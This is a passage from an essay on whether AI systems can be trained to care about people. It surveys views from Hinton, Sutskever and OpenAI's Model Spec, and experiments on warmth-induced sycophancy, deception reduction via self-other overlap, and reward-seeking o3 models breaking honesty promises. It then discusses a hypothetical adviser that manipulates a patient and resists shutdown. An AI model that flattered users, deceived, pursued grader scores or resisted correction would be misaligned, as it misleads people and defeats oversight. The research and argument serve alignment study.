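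Hinton expects a superintelligence to want to survive and gain more control, so he thinks any plan that relies on people staying in charge will fail. A baby with its mother was the only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being gets a more intelligent one to do what it wants. "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies," he said, in remarks that Fortune (2025) published.

Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with Hinton on stage at the same conference. She thought he had framed the problem wrongly and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. A supporter of Hinton could reply that Li was describing a world where people are still in control, whereas he was asking what would protect them once they no longer were. But a baby has only narrow power over its mother, since its crying can get her to feed it but not to cancel a vaccination.

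Sutskever has also returned to the subject since leaving OpenAI and founding a company called Safe Superintelligence, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025). In that interview, with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, he suggested making superintelligent systems care about sentient life, meaning every being that can feel. His aim was narrower in 2020, when he told Fridman that an AGI's drive would be to help humans flourish. The wider aim would also cover the farm animals in Yudkowsky's story about slow aliens. Patel pointed out that people would be a minority if most future sentient beings were digital. Sutskever accepted this and treated care for sentient life as one of several serious options, according to The AI Corner's *Ilya Sutskever’s New Playbook for AGI*.

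OpenAI has included care in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, but has not made it the foundation. The revised version, which OpenAI announced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company called faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach" (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). In the Spec, care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing work that people can rely on, none of which requires loving anyone.

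The previous version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) had a section headed "Love humanity", which allowed a model to say that it "loves humanity" but told it not to pretend to have feelings. The section was part of the style guidance, most of which OpenAI retired in 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) called the removal a mistake, arguing that loving humanity is not a matter of style and should have been given a higher priority instead.

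OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not fully meet the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. The company is still looking for training methods that would make the principles part of how a model behaves.

### Defining love well enough to train it

Yampolskiy doubted that anyone could turn a word like "good" into something a programmer could use. Joel Lehman proposed a narrower target in *Machine Love* (2023). He set aside the emotional experience of love and drew on psychotherapy and philosophy to treat it as partly a practical skill, "the learnable art of supporting others in their growth and development". He modeled his proposal on artificial life, a field that reproduces general principles of living things in software. Machine love would reproduce principles of love in software, so that chatbots and recommendation systems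 supported their users' growth.

This definition gives developers something to measure. An app for learning Spanish might keep people tapping every day for six months and leave them unable to order a meal. Its makers could test how well users speak and reward the software for improvement instead of time spent. The definition is harder to apply to a user who enjoys the game and never much wanted to speak Spanish, because somebody has to decide whether that person is failing to grow, and the definition does not specify who. Fridman left a similar decision to his contented flat-earther.

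Developers can also teach a concept through examples, without a complete definition. The 2025 Model Spec contained many sample conversations with good and bad replies. In one, a user who is sick of their job wants a resignation letter for the next day. The good reply first reminds them that they had wanted a stable income while saving for a home. In another, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the good reply states the scientific consensus and drops the subject. Together, the examples show roughly when OpenAI wanted a model to speak up and when to let the matter go, although no formula separates the two cases.

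Parents also teach consideration largely through examples, so Yampolskiy's demand for an exact definition may be too strict. But examples, like ratings, only show a model which reply is right and don't determine its motive for giving that reply.

### Care or a convincing imitation

Warm words are an unreliable guide to feeling, even in people. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) found that people who rated themselves as highly empathetic were no better at expressing empathy in writing. Standard psychological tests don't settle whether a language model feels anything either, because its answers are also only words. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) gave such tests to language models, which did well at understanding emotions but scored significantly below people on sharing them. Three other experiments changed a model through training and measured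 what it did afterwards.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested the effects of training models to sound warm. They took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations with chatbots and had each reply rewritten to sound warmer without changing its content. They then trained five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on the new replies. To check that the models had become warmer, they measured how much more likely each text was to follow the words "The friend said" than "The stranger said".

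The models trained for warmth sounded more like friends than the original models did, but made more mistakes. The researchers asked both versions of each model questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. Training for warmth raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on the medical questions. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 10 to 30 points.

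The researchers also measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is false. When users added a false belief to their question, such as that the capital of France is London, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The gap was about 7 points on plain questions and almost 12 when the user sounded sad.

The training had not simply damaged the models. They did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for one small model on one test. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, and these versions made about as many errors as the originals, or fewer. The study later appeared in *Nature*, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026).

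These results are strong evidence against treating a warm manner as a sign of care, since a friend who cared would correct a dangerous mistake about medicine. They are much weaker evidence against care itself, because nobody trained the models to look after anyone. The researchers tried to change only the tone of the replies, but the models became less truthful. People often soften hard truths to keep a relationship pleasant, so the models may have picked up that habit along with the tone. Training on replies that are kind but unwelcome, such as telling a worried user that a lump needs a doctor, might have a different effect, but this experiment did not test that.

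In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activity instead of its tone. They drew on brain research in which extremely altruistic people showed more overlap between how they represent themselves and how they represent others. To produce something similar in a language model, they gave it pairs of nearly identical prompts. In one, the model was planning to steal an object and had to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a character called Bob was planning the theft and the model had to suggest a room to him. The researchers then adjusted the model to reduce the difference between its internal activity on the two prompts, measured at one layer.

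The main test used a similar story. The model plays a thief in a house with a burglar called Bob, and only the model knows which room holds the expensive object. Bob asks where it is, and sending him to the room with the cheap object counts as deception. The researchers also asked the models to be honest, which made almost no difference. The last column below shows results for a new story about a treasure hunt, in which all three models deceived Bob nearly every time before training.

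| Model | Deception before training | When asked to be honest | After training | Treasure hunt, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 99.7% |
| Gemma, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 0% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 0% |

Deception dropped a lot, and in the two bigger models the drop carried over to the new story. General ability barely changed. But giving the "honest" answer means telling a burglar, Bob, where the valuables are. Someone who cared about the owner would have a good reason to lie to him, and that lie would be scored as a failure.

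There is also a simpler explanation than empathy. A model choosing a room for itself would presumably pick the one with the expensive object. If training makes it handle Bob's question like its own, it will send Bob there too, whether or not it cares about him. The models had not lost track of who was who, since at least 95% of the time they could still say where Bob believed an object was. That shows they understood Bob's point of view, but people can understand someone's point of view and still deceive them. *Artificial Empathy* (2026), a later attempt to give the approach a firmer basis, describes the earlier method as "primarily intuition-driven". It also points out that the method depends on correctly identifying which internal activity represents the model and which represents someone else.

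*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports the third experiment, which bears most directly on motives. The researchers studied reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and an automated grader scores the results. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that shares the developers' aims and one that only wants a good score will behave identically. The researchers distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader.

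Researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

The models came from different stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. At an earlier stage, the copy that believed the grader wanted the task finished broke its promise 40% of the time, and the copy that believed the grader wanted honesty broke it 24% of the time. At a late stage the figures were 87% and 9%, so a model's belief about its grader mattered much more by then.

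Anyone who saw only the second late copy would have thought it was honest, because it kept its promise 91% of the time. The experiment supports Yudkowsky's point about thumbs-up ratings, but it has limits. The models were not the ones OpenAI released, and Højmark and colleagues apply their conclusions only to the coding tasks they tested. A model might pursue high scores when it writes software but behave differently when it comforts someone. The experiment also didn't make the models choose between a reward and someone's welfare.

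A version that set patients' interests against graders' preferences would test care better than either of the other experiments. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that graders like reassuring answers but patients do better when they hear bad news plainly, and teach another copy the opposite. If both copies gave the advice that was better for patients rather than the advice graders liked, the patients' welfare would be affecting what the model did. That would not prove that the model felt anything, but the kind of care that matters for safety may not require feeling.

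### A patient who refuses treatment

Suppose an AI does come to care about people, and it advises a 74-year-old woman with a badly infected foot. Her surgeons say she will probably die within weeks without an amputation and would probably live several more years with one. She refuses because her husband lost a leg and hated the years that followed, and she would rather die at home.

An adviser that wanted only her survival and comfort would have reason to get around her refusal. It could exaggerate how painful her death would be, or wait until the fever left her too confused to object. It might do these things out of real concern for her. To rule them out, the adviser would also need to respect her right to decide about her own body, even if she decides badly.

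OpenAI's 2026 Spec supports the patient's position. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it says that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model may point out consequences that the person has overlooked and help them reconsider, but it should not treat its guess about their eventual decision as the decision. Forethought's *What should go in a model spec?* adds a related worry about kindness that nobody can switch off. Its example is a journalist who sympathises with activists and slants a story in their favour, which does harm if the activists are wrong and gives readers good reason to trust journalism less. The patient likewise needs an adviser who can describe her chances without bias.

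Respect does not tell the adviser what to do if she has misunderstood her situation. She may think that losing the foot means moving into a nursing home, when a nurse could visit her at home. The fever may already be affecting her reasoning. An adviser that accepted her refusal immediately could let her die over a mistake that one conversation would have cleared up, while one that kept arguing could wear her down. The adviser has to judge what she understands and when to stop arguing, and caring about her doesn't guarantee that it will judge well.

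Now suppose the adviser concludes that she is too confused to refuse. Her doctors examine her, find that she understands her decision, and tell the adviser to stop pressing her. When it carries on, they decide to shut it down. The adviser believes she will die if it is shut down, so the more it cares about her, the more reason it has to resist. It therefore also needs to accept correction, even when it is confident that the people correcting it are wrong. According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 Spec also requires a model to support attempts to oversee it, correct it or shut it down, and to say so openly if it disagrees.

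A defender of caring AI can object that this adviser was not very good at caring, because good care includes respect, judgment and a willingness to accept correction. Few people would describe a nurse who frightened a patient into surgery with false statistics as loving. People who love someone usually want her to live by her own values, and they try to find out whether she is frightened or misinformed before they argue with her. They also remember times they were wrong about her. Lehman's definition allows for all of this, since supporting someone's growth includes supporting her ability to make her own decisions.

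The defender is largely right about respect. Judgment is harder to defend, because loving people try to get things right but still make terrible mistakes, and wanting to understand an illness doesn't mean they understand it. Correction is harder still to defend. A daughter who was sure the doctors had misjudged her mother might fight them in court, and most people would admire her for it. An AI that fought them might also be right, but the doctors could not distinguish it from an AI whose care had gone wrong in training.

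The defender's best answer is that a caring AI would understand the doctors' position. It would see that people cannot yet check its motives and need to be able to stop it, and it would let them do so for their sake. That is a good reason, and an AI that really cared might act on it. But an AI whose care was distorted might not, and people would most need to stop that one. This is a reason to train a model separately to accept correction, as OpenAI intends, instead of trusting that care will lead it to do so. OpenAI would still have to make that training work, and the late o3 models sided with the grader even when they believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted something else.
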